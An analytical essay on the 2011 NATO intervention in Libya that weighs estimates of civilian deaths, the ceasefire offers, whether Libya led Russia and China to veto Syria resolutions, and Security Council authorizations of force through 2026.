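British ministers and officials compared Benghazi with Srebrenica, the Bosnian town where Serb forces murdered thousands of Muslim men and boys in 1995. Richards remembered a lot of talk about Srebrenica. He gave the committee estimates of the lives at risk that ranged from thousands to hundreds of thousands, without explaining their source. He also admitted he had worried about how little intelligence Britain had.

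Kuperman thinks that the danger to civilians was almost nonexistent and that the intervention made things much worse. Kuperman (2012) argued that nobody could judge the ethics or legality of an intervention without knowing its consequences. In *A Model Humanitarian Intervention*, Kuperman (2013) estimated that NATO had made the war about six times as long and seven to ten times as deadly.

He gets these multiples by comparing the actual war with how he thinks it would have gone without NATO. In the Belfer Center's *Lessons from Libya*, a policy brief based on his article, he writes that by mid-March Gaddafi had retaken most of the country and the rebels were retreating towards Egypt. He argues that without NATO the war would have ended about six weeks after it started, with about 1,000 dead, including soldiers and rebels. It lasted about 35 weeks, and he estimates that at least 7,000 more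 people died.

The calculation depends on Gaddafi's army quickly taking Benghazi and ending the rebellion everywhere else, without killing large numbers of people during or after the battle.

Kuperman has some good evidence on whether government troops would have massacred civilians. They had already retaken several towns, including Zawiya, Brega and Ajdabiya, without carrying out a massacre in any of them. He also uses figures that Human Rights Watch collected in Misrata, a city of 400,000 where the early fighting was heaviest. In the first seven weeks, 257 people were killed there and 949 were wounded, and only 30 of the wounded were women or children.

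If the army had mainly been shelling homes at random, women and children would have made up far more than 3 per cent of the wounded. At Misrata's death rate, Benghazi, with nearly 700,000 people, would have had about 450 deaths over seven weeks of fighting, a small fraction of the tens of thousands that Richards mentioned.

The Misrata figures are much less informative about men, because a wounded man could have been a fighter, a demonstrator or somebody looking for food, and counting women and children does not show which. The figures also cannot show how the army would have treated a large rebel city after capturing it, because the army never finished retaking Misrata and coalition aircraft were bombing in Libya for about three of the seven weeks.

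The retaken towns are also an imperfect guide to what would have happened in Benghazi. Chollet and Fishman, who worked on the intervention as members of Obama's National Security Council staff, defend it in *Who Lost Libya* (2015). They cite a report from Ajdabiya on 15 March, when government forces were shelling the town and hundreds of cars full of families were fleeing towards Benghazi. Many of the people most afraid of Gaddafi had therefore left before his troops arrived, and the troops had held the town for only a few days when the bombing began. Benghazi was the last big rebel stronghold in the east, so people there had fewer places to flee.

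Kuperman goes too far when he claims that the government never intentionally targeted civilians. He cites the United Nations for his claim that protesters started the violence in all four cities where the conflict began. But the UN commission of inquiry had inferred an intention to kill demonstrators, and in 2012 it concluded that Gaddafi's forces had committed crimes against humanity. In Al-Bayda, one of the four cities, security forces opened fire on a funeral for two slain students and killed 17 more people, according to Airwars' *All Belligerents in Libya, 2011*.

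Over the whole war, Airwars attributes between 869 and 1,999 likely civilian deaths to Gaddafi's forces. By its lowest figures, they were responsible for about three-quarters of the civilians killed by all sides. Airwars thinks the true total was almost certainly significantly higher, because many killings on the ground went unrecorded.

Neither the UN evidence nor the Airwars count establishes that Gaddafi planned to massacre the people of Benghazi. In his reply to Chollet and Fishman, Kuperman points out that Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch never warned of an impending massacre. George Joffé, a Libya specialist at King's College London, told the Foreign Affairs Committee that the fear of one had been "vastly overstated", and the committee agreed in its 2016 report that the government had overstated the threat. The National's *The imperfect nature of the UK's Libya report* objected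 that Libyans on either side in 2011 would have found this claim peculiar, given how Gaddafi's forces had responded to the uprising. The objection describes the regime fairly, but the regime's general brutality is not evidence that it planned a massacre in Benghazi.

Kuperman's assumption of a quick victory is the weaker of the two. *Don't Blame NATO for Libya*, in The National Interest, calls it rather optimistic to think the rebels would have given up once Gaddafi's troops marched into Benghazi, because the army would still have had to overrun Misrata and other rebel cities. Hamid, in *Everyone says the Libya intervention was a failure. They're wrong*, does not think Gaddafi could have dealt the opposition a decisive blow. He points out that no side had won a clear military victory in any of the Arab Spring conflicts, even with huge advantages in manpower and equipment.

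Jeangène Vilmer goes further and suggests that without intervention Libya would probably have become another Syria, with Gaddafi still in power after five years of civil war and tens if not hundreds of thousands of people dead or displaced. That is also a guess, and he admits that Gaddafi had weaker forces than the Syrian government and no ally willing to give him military support. In *No, Libya Intervention Wasn't Humanitarian Success*, a Cato Institute reply to Hamid, Benjamin Friedman grants that the rebels might have held on, but expects that casualties would then have continued at roughly their 2011 pace, about a fifth of Syria's annual toll.

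The defenders' two main arguments are in some tension. A stronger Libyan army would have been more likely to capture a city of 700,000 people and massacre them, but it would also make Kuperman's short war more plausible. An army too weak to win can still shell a city for months, as happened in Misrata, but that is not the danger Western leaders described in March.

The multiples depend heavily on how many people would have died without NATO's intervention. If capturing Benghazi and Misrata, and punishing the rebels afterwards, had killed another 3,000 people, the war without NATO would have killed 4,000, and the intervention would have doubled the death toll rather than multiplied it by seven. If the additional deaths had numbered 7,000 instead of 3,000, equal to about 1 per cent of Benghazi's population, the death toll would have been the same with or without NATO.

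The death toll is uncertain too. MERIP's *Libya's Lessons* (2012) reported estimates as high as 30,000 and general agreement that most people had died after the Council authorized force. In 2013 the new Libyan government counted 4,700 dead on the rebel side and 2,100 missing from both sides, which roughly matches Kuperman's total once loyalist deaths are added. But Jeangène Vilmer cites independent databases that put all deaths between 2,000 and 6,000. If those figures and Kuperman's baseline of 1,000 deaths are right, the intervention made the war two to six times as deadly.

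The intervening governments had good reason to stop Gaddafi's army outside Benghazi. A battle in the city was imminent, arrests and killings would very likely have followed, and waiting for better intelligence would have left it too late to help. The governments had much less reason to predict a massacre like the one at Srebrenica. The air strikes ended the immediate threat to the city while Gaddafi was still in power, so stopping the army did not require removing him. The authorization had no end date, so aircraft could have struck again whenever his troops advanced.

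### The ceasefire offers

Misrata was the best argument for continuing the air campaign. Government forces kept attacking the city after Benghazi was safe, and Fox told the Foreign Affairs Committee that they had even attacked its hospital. According to Imhof, shelling of the city's Doufan neighbourhood killed a 13-year-old boy and injured six other civilians on 29 June, more than three months into the campaign. Richards asked whether Britain should have been happy to see Misrata fall, and it is hard to argue that it should have been.

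Protecting civilians in Misrata required breaking the siege or getting the army to withdraw. Whether it also required removing Gaddafi depends on whether a ceasefire could have worked while he stayed in power, and there were several opportunities to find out.

According to Kuperman, the first ceasefire offer came within days of the start of the bombing on 19 March. Charles Kubic, a retired American admiral, had been arranging talks between Gaddafi's commanders and the US military's Africa Command. He later told *The Washington Times* that the commanders had offered to stop fighting and pull back to the outskirts of the cities. He also said Gaddafi was willing to step down if his inner circle could leave Libya freely and the army kept enough strength to fight radical Islamists. Kuperman writes that on 22 March the State Department ordered Africa Command to end the talks.

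Kubic's story calls for caution because he is one witness speaking years later, and nobody established whether Gaddafi would have kept the bargain. According to Cameron, Gaddafi had just broken a ceasefire he had declared himself. But Kubic says the next step was only a 72-hour truce, and with coalition aircraft overhead, the intervening governments could have tried one at little risk.

In April, Norway tried to negotiate Gaddafi's departure. Imhof found that France and Britain had apparently undermined the effort. Jonas Gahr Støre, Norway's foreign minister at the time, believes the talks could, with real international commitment, have led to a less dramatic outcome and avoided the collapse of the Libyan state. If he is right, the governments may have missed a chance to secure Gaddafi's departure without about six more months of war.

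The other offers would have left Gaddafi in office, at least at first. He accepted the African Union's plan in April, and on 26 May his government offered a ceasefire, negotiations on a constitution and compensation for victims. The rebels rejected both, and Kuperman says the Obama administration supported them each time.

American officials, including Chollet, met Gaddafi's representatives in Tunis in July. Chollet and Fishman write that the Libyans would not discuss terms for him to step aside and blamed foreign agents and al-Qaeda for the rebellion. After the war, some of these officials said that nobody in Gaddafi's family or inner circle had expected to lose during the first months of bombing. Chollet and Fishman conclude that Gaddafi's intransigence, not NATO, turned a mission to protect civilians into one that led to regime change.

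The Tunis meeting is good evidence that Gaddafi would not resign, but it does not show that he would have kept attacking towns under a monitored ceasefire that left him in office, because the rebels and the governments supporting them never agreed to one. Kuperman replies that the Americans were demanding a unilateral surrender and then blaming Gaddafi for refusing it.

The intervening governments had reasons to prefer Gaddafi's defeat. A ceasefire might have required foreign monitors on the ground and aircraft overhead for years, and it could have split the country, as the African Union had admitted. It might also have collapsed, as his ceasefire in March did. These were real drawbacks, but they do not show that civilians could be protected only by removing him. Under Richards's plan, Britain and its allies could have resumed the bombing if the talks broke down.

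The Foreign Affairs Committee reached a similar conclusion in its 2016 report, which found a drift into "an opportunist policy of regime change". Richards's testimony fits "drift" well, but "opportunist" is harder to support, because he described people who had persuaded themselves within days that civilians would never be safe under Gaddafi. They may have been wrong, and they did not test the belief, but he gave no sign that they were insincere.

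Richards also accepted that states should not begin a campaign unless they are committed to stabilizing the country afterwards. He made an exception for emergencies, since nobody trying to save Benghazi had time to work out what Libya would look like a year later. That excuse applies to the first days of bombing but not to the following months, when the intervening governments were helping to bring down a state and had no intention of sending troops to keep order afterwards. Richards thought that stabilizing Libya properly would have taken tens of thousands of soldiers.

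Jeangène Vilmer argues that the aftermath should not be blamed on the intervention. Libya held a fairly successful election in July 2012, and its next civil war did not begin until May 2014. Kuperman starts counting the harm earlier and includes reprisal killings by the victorious rebels and the spread of weapons and fighters to Mali, where a rebellion broke out after Gaddafi's defeat.

Rebels also endangered civilians while NATO was still bombing. Tawergha, a town near Misrata that had been loyal to Gaddafi, was home to more than 40,000 people, most of them black. Rebel artillery reportedly killed between 24 and 74 of them on 10 August 2011, and rebels then drove out the population, on the grounds that some residents had fought for Gaddafi as mercenaries. Gabriel Farag, who fled, told Airwars that the rebels had taken away 130 men, including his brother, and that nobody knew what had happened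 to them. Resolution 1973 authorized states to protect civilians in Tawergha as much as those in Misrata. Ten years later, most of Tawergha's residents still could not go home.

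## Whether Libya caused the vetoes on Syria

Protests against Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, spread in March 2011, the month the bombing of Libya began, and his security forces attacked the protesters. By early October the UN estimated that nearly 3,000 people had died. Russia and China then vetoed the first of many draft resolutions on Syria, and critics of the Libyan campaign have since included Syria among the harms it caused. They argue that Russia and China refused to give the intervening governments another resolution because of how those governments had used Resolution 1973.

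Russia was angry about Libya, but that anger caused the vetoes only if Russia and China would have let the Syrian drafts pass had NATO stopped once Benghazi was safe.

### The vote of 4 October 2011

Russia was willing to criticize Assad while NATO was still bombing Libya. On 3 August the Council condemned the Syrian authorities' use of force against civilians in a presidential statement, which needs the consent of every member. Britain, France, Germany and Portugal then wrote a draft resolution that Gérard Araud, the French ambassador, said was close to the August statement.

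According to the United Nations summary of the meeting, the draft demanded that the Syrian government stop using force against civilians and release political prisoners, and urged all sides to reject extremism. After 30 days the Council would have reviewed the situation and considered its options, including measures under Article 41. Mark Lyall Grant of the United Kingdom said the sponsors had removed sanctions from the text and mentioned Article 41 to make clear that any later steps would be non-military.

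The draft resolution on Syria that Russia and China vetoed won nine votes, from Bosnia and Herzegovina, Colombia, France, Gabon, Germany, Nigeria, Portugal, the United Kingdom and the United States. Germany had abstained in March on authorizing force in Libya. Lebanon and South Africa had voted for it but were among the four members that abstained on Syria.

Churkin said that Syria could not be considered apart from Libya, and he was alarmed to hear people describe the Libyan operation as a model for NATO's future actions. But he also gave other reasons for the veto. He objected to the draft's accusatory tone towards Damascus and its threat of sanctions, and he warned that the fall of Assad's government could destabilize the whole region. He said the disagreement was over political approaches, not wording.

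Baso Sangqu of South Africa made the argument about Libya more directly. He said that states had abused earlier Council texts and gone far beyond their mandates, and he feared that punitive measures against Syria were "a prelude to other actions". Li Baodong of China, who did not mention Libya, said that the Council should respect Syria's sovereignty and that sanctions might make things worse.

Susan Rice denied that the draft had anything to do with military intervention. She said the governments using Libya as a ruse would rather sell arms to the Syrian regime than stand with the Syrian people.

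President Dmitry Medvedev defended the veto three days later. According to The Moscow Times' *Medvedev Defends Veto of UN Resolution on Syria* (2011), he said the sponsors had refused to add a Russian clause ruling out foreign military interference. He took this to mean that they were "not excluding a repetition of the Libyan scenario", although they had told Russia privately that they understood Syria was not Libya. He also said Assad's government would have to go if it could not reform, but that Syrians should decide this, not NATO.

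Medvedev's testimony is the best evidence for the view that Libya influenced the vetoes on Syria. He had chosen not to veto Resolution 1973 and had defended that choice against Putin's criticism, so he did not habitually oppose Western drafts. Sangqu separately confirmed that the sponsors of the Syria draft had rejected language ruling out military intervention.

Rice had the better legal argument, because nothing in the draft permitted force. The Council would have needed another resolution to authorize bombing Syria, and Russia could have vetoed it. But Russia had some reason to fear that a first resolution would make the second harder to stop. The Council had adopted sanctions on Libya under Article 41 and then authorized force nineteen days later. The United States and Britain had claimed that existing resolutions allowed them to invade Iraq. And in August 2011 Obama, Cameron and Sarkozy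 had called on Assad to step down, as they had with Gaddafi.

### A draft that ruled out force

The sponsors of the next draft gave Russia much of what Medvedev had said was missing. Morocco submitted it on behalf of the Arab League, and its nineteen sponsors included Libya's new government. It supported the League's plan for a political transition, under which Assad would hand his powers to his deputy. The Council voted on the draft on 4 February 2012.

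The UN Security Council's *6711th meeting* (2012) records that vote. Lyall Grant said the sponsors had made concessions, adding assurances that the text neither imposed regime change nor authorized intervention, and removing a passage about weapons and a mention of the League's own sanctions. Hardeep Singh Puri of India, which had objected strongly to the Libyan campaign, noted that the draft expressly ruled out force under Article 42. Every member except Russia and China voted for it, including India and South Africa.

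Neither Churkin nor Li named Libya when explaining his veto. Churkin said that influential governments had undermined a settlement from the start by calling for regime change and encouraging armed struggle, and that the draft sent a biased signal. He complained that the sponsors had ignored Russia's amendments. Russia had wanted the opposition to distance itself from violent extremists, armed groups to stop their attacks while the army withdrew from the cities, and the Arab League's mediators to show more flexibility. None of the amendments was about foreign military action.

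If Russia's main worry in October had been that a resolution might lead to an air campaign, it should have found the February draft much easier to accept. Russia vetoed that draft too, over how the text divided responsibility between Assad and his opponents. Libya could still partly explain the vetoes, because Russia may have learned from it to distrust the sponsors' political aims as well as their military ones. Ruling out force under the Charter also would not have stopped foreign governments from arming the rebels, as France had done in Libya.

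In March 2011 China had abstained partly out of deference to the Arab League. In February 2012 the League again asked for the Council's support, this time for a plan that did not involve force, but China vetoed the draft resolution. Li said that the Council should not put pressure on Syria for "a prejudged result of the dialogue". China may have concluded from Libya that a request from the region could lead to the overthrow of a government, or it may never have been willing to defer to the League on requests it disliked this much. Li's speech is consistent with either explanation.

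### The later vetoes

Russia and China also cast the next two vetoes on Syria together. The votes below are given in the order for, against and abstaining. They come from *The Security Council Veto*, a list kept by Security Council Report, an organization that follows the Council's work.

| Date | Draft resolution | Vote | Libya named in the explanation of the veto? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 October 2011 | Condemned the repression and mentioned possible measures under Article 41 | 9–2–4 | Russia yes, China no |
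| 4 February 2012 | Supported the Arab League's plan for a political transition | 13–2–0 | Neither |
| 19 July 2012 | Extended the UN observer mission and threatened sanctions | 11–2–2 | Neither, though Russia warned of military intervention |
| 22 May 2014 | Referred Syria to the International Criminal Court | 13–2–0 | Russia yes, China no |

The July 2012 draft gave the Syrian government ten days to stop using heavy weapons and pull its forces back from towns, and threatened sanctions if it did not. Churkin said Russia could not accept a Chapter VII text that opened the way to military intervention, and that the sponsors had failed to rule this out. This echoed Medvedev's complaint. But Gert Rosenthal of Guatemala pointed out that the draft relied on Article 41, which does not cover armed force, and Lyall Grant called the Russian reading "irrational", according to the United Nations' *Security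 Council Fails to Adopt Draft Resolution on Syria* (2012). Puri again voted in favour, while South Africa and Pakistan abstained.

By May 2014 more than 160,000 people had died in Syria. When France proposed referring the war to the International Criminal Court, Churkin again cited Libya. According to the UN Security Council record, he argued that the Libyan referral of 2011 had "added fuel to the flames of conflict" and that the court had then ignored the civilians killed by NATO bombing. He also claimed that the French draft was meant to prepare the ground for military intervention. Wang Min of China said his government always had reservations about the Council referring particular countries to the court.

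Russia and China had voted to refer Libya to the International Criminal Court in 2011, so their vetoes of a Syrian referral in 2014 were a change, and the intervention in Libya is a plausible reason for it. However, Libya's delegate had welcomed the 2011 referral, while Syria's opposed the one in 2014, and governments that insist on sovereignty could treat the two cases differently for that reason alone. China's delegate, Wang, also argued that a referral would damage peace talks in Geneva.

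Russia vetoed fourteen more draft resolutions on Syria between October 2016 and July 2023, and China joined it on six of them. None of the fourteen would have authorized force.

| Subject | Dates and votes | China's position |
|---|---|---|
| Fighting in Aleppo and Idlib | 8 October 2016 (11–2–2), 5 December 2016 (11–3–1), 19 September 2019 (12–2–1) | Abstained in October 2016, then vetoed twice |
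| Chemical weapons | 28 February 2017 (9–3–3), 12 April 2017 (10–2–3), 24 October 2017 (11–2–2), 16 November 2017 (11–2–2), 17 November 2017 (12–2–1), 10 April 2018 (12–2–1) | Vetoed in February 2017, then abstained |
| Aid deliveries across Syria's borders | 20 December 2019 (13–2–0), 7 July 2020 (13–2–0), 10 July 2020 (13–2–0), 8 July 2022 (13–1–1), 11 July 2023 (13–1–1) | Vetoed three times, then abstained |

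Four of the drafts on chemical weapons concerned investigations into who had used them, according to JusticeInfo's *Russia's 12 UN vetoes on Syria*. It is hard to see how Libya could explain these vetoes, because Russia voted in 2015, after the Libya intervention, to create the team of investigators whose work it refused to extend in 2017. The difference in 2017 was that the investigators were blaming Assad's government.

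The United States, Britain and France bombed Syrian targets without any authorization four days after the veto of April 2018, so blocking the investigation did not protect Syria from an attack. This weakens a possible defense of the Russian position, that a finding of guilt would give Western governments a reason to bomb. The veto did make it harder to establish officially who was responsible.

The Russian air force also fought on Assad's side from September 2015, so later drafts that called for an end to attacks on Aleppo or Idlib would have limited Russia's own operations. That gave Russia a reason to veto them regardless of what had happened in Libya.

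China's record from 2016 is less consistent than Russia's. It vetoed sanctions over chemical weapons but did not join Russia in vetoing investigations into their use, which fits a dislike of punishing governments. That dislike does not explain why China vetoed a seven-day halt to attacks in Aleppo, or why it stopped vetoing drafts on aid deliveries after 2020.

### Russia's interests in Syria

Rice's accusation about arms had some basis. *Kremlin Not Hardening Policy With Syria Veto* (Oliphant, 2011), a news analysis published the day after the first veto, reported that Russia had more than $4 billion in active arms contracts with Syria for fighter aircraft, air defence missiles, artillery and anti-tank weapons. Syria also hosted Russia's only naval base outside the former Soviet Union, at the port of Tartus. Russian companies were drilling for oil and building gas plants in Syria, and the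 embassy in Damascus put exports to the country at $1.1 billion in 2010.

Timofei Bordachyov, a Moscow foreign policy analyst, told Oliphant that Russia had sold weapons to Gaddafi too, but that its ties to Assad were closer. According to openDemocracy's comparison of the two crises, Gaddafi had no true friends and his foreign partners soon turned to his opponents, while Iran, Russia and the Lebanese movement Hizbullah helped keep Assad's government in power.

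Arms sales alone cannot explain the vetoes, because Russia had recently given up sales to vote with Western governments. The uprising in Libya, where Russia had supported an arms embargo, cost Russia's state arms exporter $4 billion by the company's own estimate. Russia also lost a contract for air defence missiles because of the sanctions on Iran that it supported in 2010. These losses could have made Russia less willing to lose Syria as a customer too. If so, Libya did influence the Syrian vote, but through lost income rather than a broken mandate.

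The naval base and the alliance probably mattered more, since Russia could not easily replace them. They also help explain the vetoes on chemical weapons investigations, which the grievance over Libya does not explain. They do little to explain China's vetoes, because China had no base in Syria and no comparable alliance with Assad.

### The vetoes on Myanmar and Zimbabwe

Russia and China had jointly vetoed drafts about governments' treatment of their own people before the 2011 intervention in Libya. In January 2007 they blocked a draft that called on Myanmar to stop military attacks on civilians in ethnic minority regions. In July 2008 they blocked one that would have condemned Zimbabwe's government for violence against civilians after an election and imposed sanctions. Each draft received nine votes in favor, as did the draft on Syria in October 2011.

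Neither country had a Russian naval base, and neither vote could have been a reaction to the intervention in Libya. The similarity suggests that the Syrian drafts would have met resistance even without that intervention. Gaddafi's Libya, then an elected member of the Council, also voted against the Zimbabwe draft.

South Africa was less hostile to Council pressure on Syria after the Libyan campaign than it had been to pressure on Myanmar and Zimbabwe before it. It voted against the drafts on Myanmar in 2007 and Zimbabwe in 2008. On Syria, it abstained in October 2011 while complaining about Libya, voted in favour in February 2012, and abstained again that July.

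Several analysts Oliphant interviewed thought Russia's abstention on Libya was unusual and its veto on Syria was a return to normal policy. Fyodor Lukyanov, editor of the journal *Russia in Global Affairs*, called the abstention "an exception" and said Moscow went back very firmly to its old line once it saw how quickly a no-fly zone had become a full war. Pavel Baev, of the Peace Research Institute in Oslo, thought Moscow had abstained because it was nervous about backing the losing side. Gaddafi's long resistance might then have persuaded it that Assad could survive.

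Both analysts thought Libya helped to end a brief experiment, and neither thought Russia had been generally willing to approve such measures before 2011. But the older policy was never absolute, as Russia and China had voted for sanctions on Gaddafi's government in February 2011. It therefore doesn't fully explain why they refused even to mention possible sanctions on Assad's government eight months later. Russia's interests and the memory of Libya both help to explain that refusal.

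### The texts Russia accepted

In April 2012, two months after its second veto, Russia voted for two resolutions on Syria that supported Kofi Annan's peace plan and sent up to 300 unarmed observers to monitor a ceasefire. The resolutions made demands of the Syrian government but did not threaten it with sanctions. In July 2012, Russia vetoed a draft that threatened sanctions, then voted the next day to keep the observers in Syria for a final 30 days without that threat.

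Resolution 2118, which the Council adopted unanimously in September 2013, is harder to reconcile with the idea that Libya had destroyed Russia's willingness to cooperate. It required Syria to give up its chemical weapons after a chemical attack near Damascus had killed hundreds of people and the United States had threatened air strikes. In it, the Council also said it would impose measures under Chapter VII if Syria did not comply.

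In July 2012 Russia refused to accept a threat under Chapter VII because, it said, such a text could lead to military intervention. Fourteen months later it voted for such a threat in Resolution 2118, although American forces had just been preparing to attack. Russia accepted the threat this time because Assad had agreed to the terms, and the agreement made American strikes less likely and left him in power. Moscow is unlikely to have come to trust Washington in the meantime. Like the July draft, Resolution 2118 required a further vote before anyone could impose the threatened measures.

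Churkin himself cited Resolution 2118 in May 2014 as proof of what the permanent members could do when united, and also mentioned a resolution on humanitarian aid from earlier that year. Russia's votes therefore track the consequences for Assad much more closely than the risk of another Libya. Russia accepted texts that Assad could tolerate and vetoed those that threatened or condemned him.

### How much Libya contributed

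About two and a half years into the Syrian war, the International Peace Institute's Global Observatory argued that evidence of a clear link between Libya and the vetoes was "surprisingly thin". China had not mentioned Libya in its formal statements to the Council on Syria, and Russia had mentioned it only some of the time. The Global Observatory also questioned why the Libyan precedent should matter more to Russia than to India, which had criticized NATO too but later voted for draft resolutions on Syria. It attributed the deadlock to the politics of Syria itself.

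Some details in the analysis are wrong. It lists Brazil among the critics that supported vetoed drafts, but Brazil abstained in October 2011 and had left the Council before the next vote. It also describes Russia's rhetoric about Libya as stronger than ever around the third veto, but in the UN summary of that meeting, Churkin warns of intervention without naming Libya.

The comparison with India is also weaker than it appears. India could vote for a draft without committing itself to anything because it knew Russia would block it, whereas Russia's vote could determine whether the resolution passed. Russia had also let Resolution 1973 through with an abstention that Putin publicly attacked, and by October 2011 Putin had announced that he would return to the presidency. Russian officials therefore had more reason than Indian ones to avoid the same mistake.

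The opposite view, that Libya was the main cause, does not easily explain the February 2012 vote, the vetoes on investigations or the vetoes that came before Libya. Brockmeier et al. (2015), in *The Impact of the Libya Intervention Debates on Norms of Protection*, take a middle position. They conclude that the controversies about Libya "exacerbated" the deadlock over Syria, which treats Libya as a contributor but not the origin. They also note that the Council later authorized force for peace operations elsewhere, so the deadlock did not extend to every conflict.

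"Exacerbated" seems the right word, though Libya's influence varied greatly over time. It was probably greatest in October 2011, when the war was still going on and Medvedev, who had taken a political risk by abstaining in March, cited Libya as his reason for the veto. A clause ruling out intervention might have changed Russia's vote then, although Churkin's remark about a conflict of political approaches suggests otherwise. Libya mattered less in February 2012 and very little by 2017. Even if NATO had stopped at Benghazi, Russia would most likely have protected Assad once his government was in serious danger.

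Citing Libya was also useful to Russia, whether or not Libya motivated its vetoes. Churkin could use it to defend an ally with a complaint that South Africa, India and Brazil shared, which was a more respectable argument in the Council than arms contracts or a naval base. His public statements are therefore poor evidence of why Moscow voted as it did.

Internal documents would be much better evidence. Churkin's instructions before the October vote and Russian papers on the clause the sponsors refused could show whether Moscow had decided to abstain or vote in favour if it got the clause. Araud said the Council had been working on a message to Syria since May, so Russian papers from that spring would help date the decision. If Moscow had already ruled out any binding text before the campaign in Libya turned into a war for Tripoli, NATO's conduct there could have done little more than confirm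 its choice. Chinese papers could show whether Beijing had its own reasons or was mainly avoiding a split with Moscow. British, French and American records of the same talks might explain why the sponsors refused to rule out intervention in October 2011 but agreed to rule out force four months later.

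## What force the Council has authorized since 2011

None of the vetoed drafts on Syria would have authorized force, so those vetoes do not show whether the Council lost its ability to agree on force. Members' votes on drafts that would have authorized it are better evidence.

A collapse could mean that the Council stopped authorizing force altogether, that it stopped authorizing force against governments that object, or that its members stopped trusting open-ended wording like that of Resolution 1973. The Council has continued to authorize force since 2011, but almost never against the wishes of the government concerned. Its members' tolerance of open-ended wording has varied a good deal from case to case.

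### The authorizations and their terms

The table lists the main new authorizations after Resolution 1973, with votes in the order for, against and abstaining.

| Resolution | Vote | Target | Consent | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1975, Côte d'Ivoire, March 2011 | 15–0–0 | Attacks on civilians, especially with heavy weapons | Yes from Alassane Ouattara, the president the UN recognized; no from Laurent Gbagbo | The UN mission's term, to 30 June 2011 |
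| 2085, Mali, December 2012 | 15–0–0 | Extremist and other armed groups in the north | Yes | One year |
| 2098, Democratic Republic of the Congo, March 2013 | 15–0–0 | Armed groups in the east | Yes | 31 March 2014 |
| 2127, Central African Republic, December 2013 | 15–0–0 | Armed groups attacking civilians | Yes | One year for the African force, a "temporary period" for French troops |
| 2240, high seas off Libya, October 2015 | 14–0–1 | Migrant smugglers and their boats | States had to seek it from the country where a boat was registered | One year |
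| 2304, South Sudan, August 2016 | 11–0–4 | Anyone attacking civilians or the UN in the capital, Juba | The government objected, then agreed | 15 December 2016 |
| 2699, Haiti, October 2023 | 13–0–2 | Gangs | Yes | One year |
| 2793, Haiti, September 2025 | 12–0–3 | Gangs | Yes | One year |
| 2803, Gaza, November 2025 | 13–0–2 | Armed groups, including Hamas | Yes from Israel and the Palestinian Authority; no from Hamas | 31 December 2027 |

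Russia and China voted for all five resolutions adopted up to 2015 and abstained on all four adopted since. This timing makes Libya a less likely cause of the abstentions. Resolution 1975 was adopted too early to be useful evidence, eleven days after the bombing of Libya began. But Russia and China voted for the Mali resolution five months after jointly vetoing a third draft on Syria, and they supported the resolutions on Mali and the Central African Republic even though France, which had led the attack on Gaddafi, drafted both. By the time the abstentions began, Russia had annexed Crimea and was fighting in Syria, so it had newer reasons to distance itself from Western drafts.

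China and Russia now abstain even on fairly routine mandates. In November 2025 the Council renewed its force in Abyei, an area that Sudan and South Sudan both claim, for one year, with China, Pakistan and Russia abstaining, according to Security Council Report's *Status Update since our November Forecast* (2025). The same three had abstained in September on a Haiti resolution, which also passed.

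Most of these operations helped a government against its armed opponents. In Congo the Council created a brigade of about 3,000 soldiers to "neutralize" rebel groups, alongside the national army or alone. This went further than its mandates for earlier UN peacekeepers, and the Council called the brigade an exception that set no precedent. In June 2023 Mali's military rulers told a later UN force to leave, and within weeks the Council voted unanimously to end the mission.

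### Authorities that objected

In Côte d'Ivoire, the Council in practice authorized force against a functioning administration that objected. Gbagbo held the presidential palace and commanded much of the army, and he had ordered the UN mission out of the country months before French and UN helicopters fired on his heavy weapons. Legally, however, his objection was not the government's, because the UN had certified that Ouattara won the election, and African organizations recognized Ouattara as president.

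Gaza is similar. Hamas had governed the territory since 2007 and rejected Resolution 2803, which tasked an international force with helping to disarm it. The Palestinian Authority, which most governments treat as representing the Palestinians, welcomed the resolution. Russia and China complained that it left too much unclear but abstained, both citing its support from Palestinian and Arab governments. China had given much the same reason for letting Resolution 1973 pass.

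South Sudan is the hardest case to classify, because the Council approved force over a recognized government's objection but sent no troops until that government had accepted them. After heavy fighting in Juba in July 2016, the Council added a protection force of up to 4,000 troops to the UN mission already there, and allowed it to confront "any actor" preparing attacks on civilians or UN staff, which could include the national army. South Sudan's delegate objected at the meeting, and Russia and China abstained, complaining that the host state had not agreed. But the mission was in the country by consent, the neighbouring states had asked for the extra troops, and the government accepted them about three weeks later.

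None of the nine resolutions therefore led to foreign forces fighting a recognized government against its will, as Resolution 1973 had.

### End dates and tighter wording

Resolution 1973 had no end date, and nearly every authorization in the table has one. The Council had often set end dates before 2011, so this is not necessarily a lesson of Libya. It gave a French-led operation in Rwanda two months in 1994, and it initially authorized the international force in Afghanistan for six months at a time, starting in 2001.

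The vote on migrant smuggling is better evidence, because it concerned Libya itself. European governments had hoped to pursue smugglers into Libyan waters and perhaps ashore. Libya's UN-recognized government refused, and the sponsors limited the resolution to the high seas. They also avoided the phrase "all necessary measures" and allowed "all measures commensurate to the specific circumstances" against smugglers. Russia and China voted for this text, and only Venezuela abstained.

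The Gaza resolution is evidence to the contrary. It authorizes "all necessary measures" for more than two years and gives the force a wide range of tasks, from securing borders to destroying military infrastructure. Russia and China did not veto it, as they would have if they had decided after Libya to block every broadly worded authorization.

### The war on Iran and the Strait of Hormuz

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel began bombing Iran without Council authorization. Iran struck back at Israel and at Gulf states that host American bases. It also attacked merchant ships in the Strait of Hormuz, through which about a fifth of the world's oil travels, and reportedly laid mines there.

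The Council at first sided with the Gulf states. On 11 March 2026 it adopted Resolution 2817, which condemned Iran's attacks on seven neighbouring countries but did not authorize force. The vote was thirteen to none, with Russia and China abstaining (UN Security Council, *Resolution 2817 (2026)*). The resolution was co-sponsored by 136 states, and a rival Russian draft failed to get the nine votes it needed (Security Council Report, 2026).

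Bahrain then sought a resolution authorizing force and circulated its first draft on 21 March 2026. The draft invoked Chapter VII and would have let states use all necessary means "in and around" the strait to keep it open. Like Resolution 1973, it had no end date, so the authorization would have lasted until the Council decided otherwise. Security Council Report's *Middle East Crisis* (2026) describes the negotiations in detail.

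Many members objected to the draft. Russia and China said it could legitimize force without clear limits. Britain and France, which had relied on the loose wording of Resolution 1973 in 2011, now wanted tighter wording. Britain asked for more precise language and raised the question of a time limit, while France wanted to permit only defensive action. Russia and China broke the "silence procedure", under which a draft moves forward unless somebody objects before a deadline, and so did France, with Greece's support.

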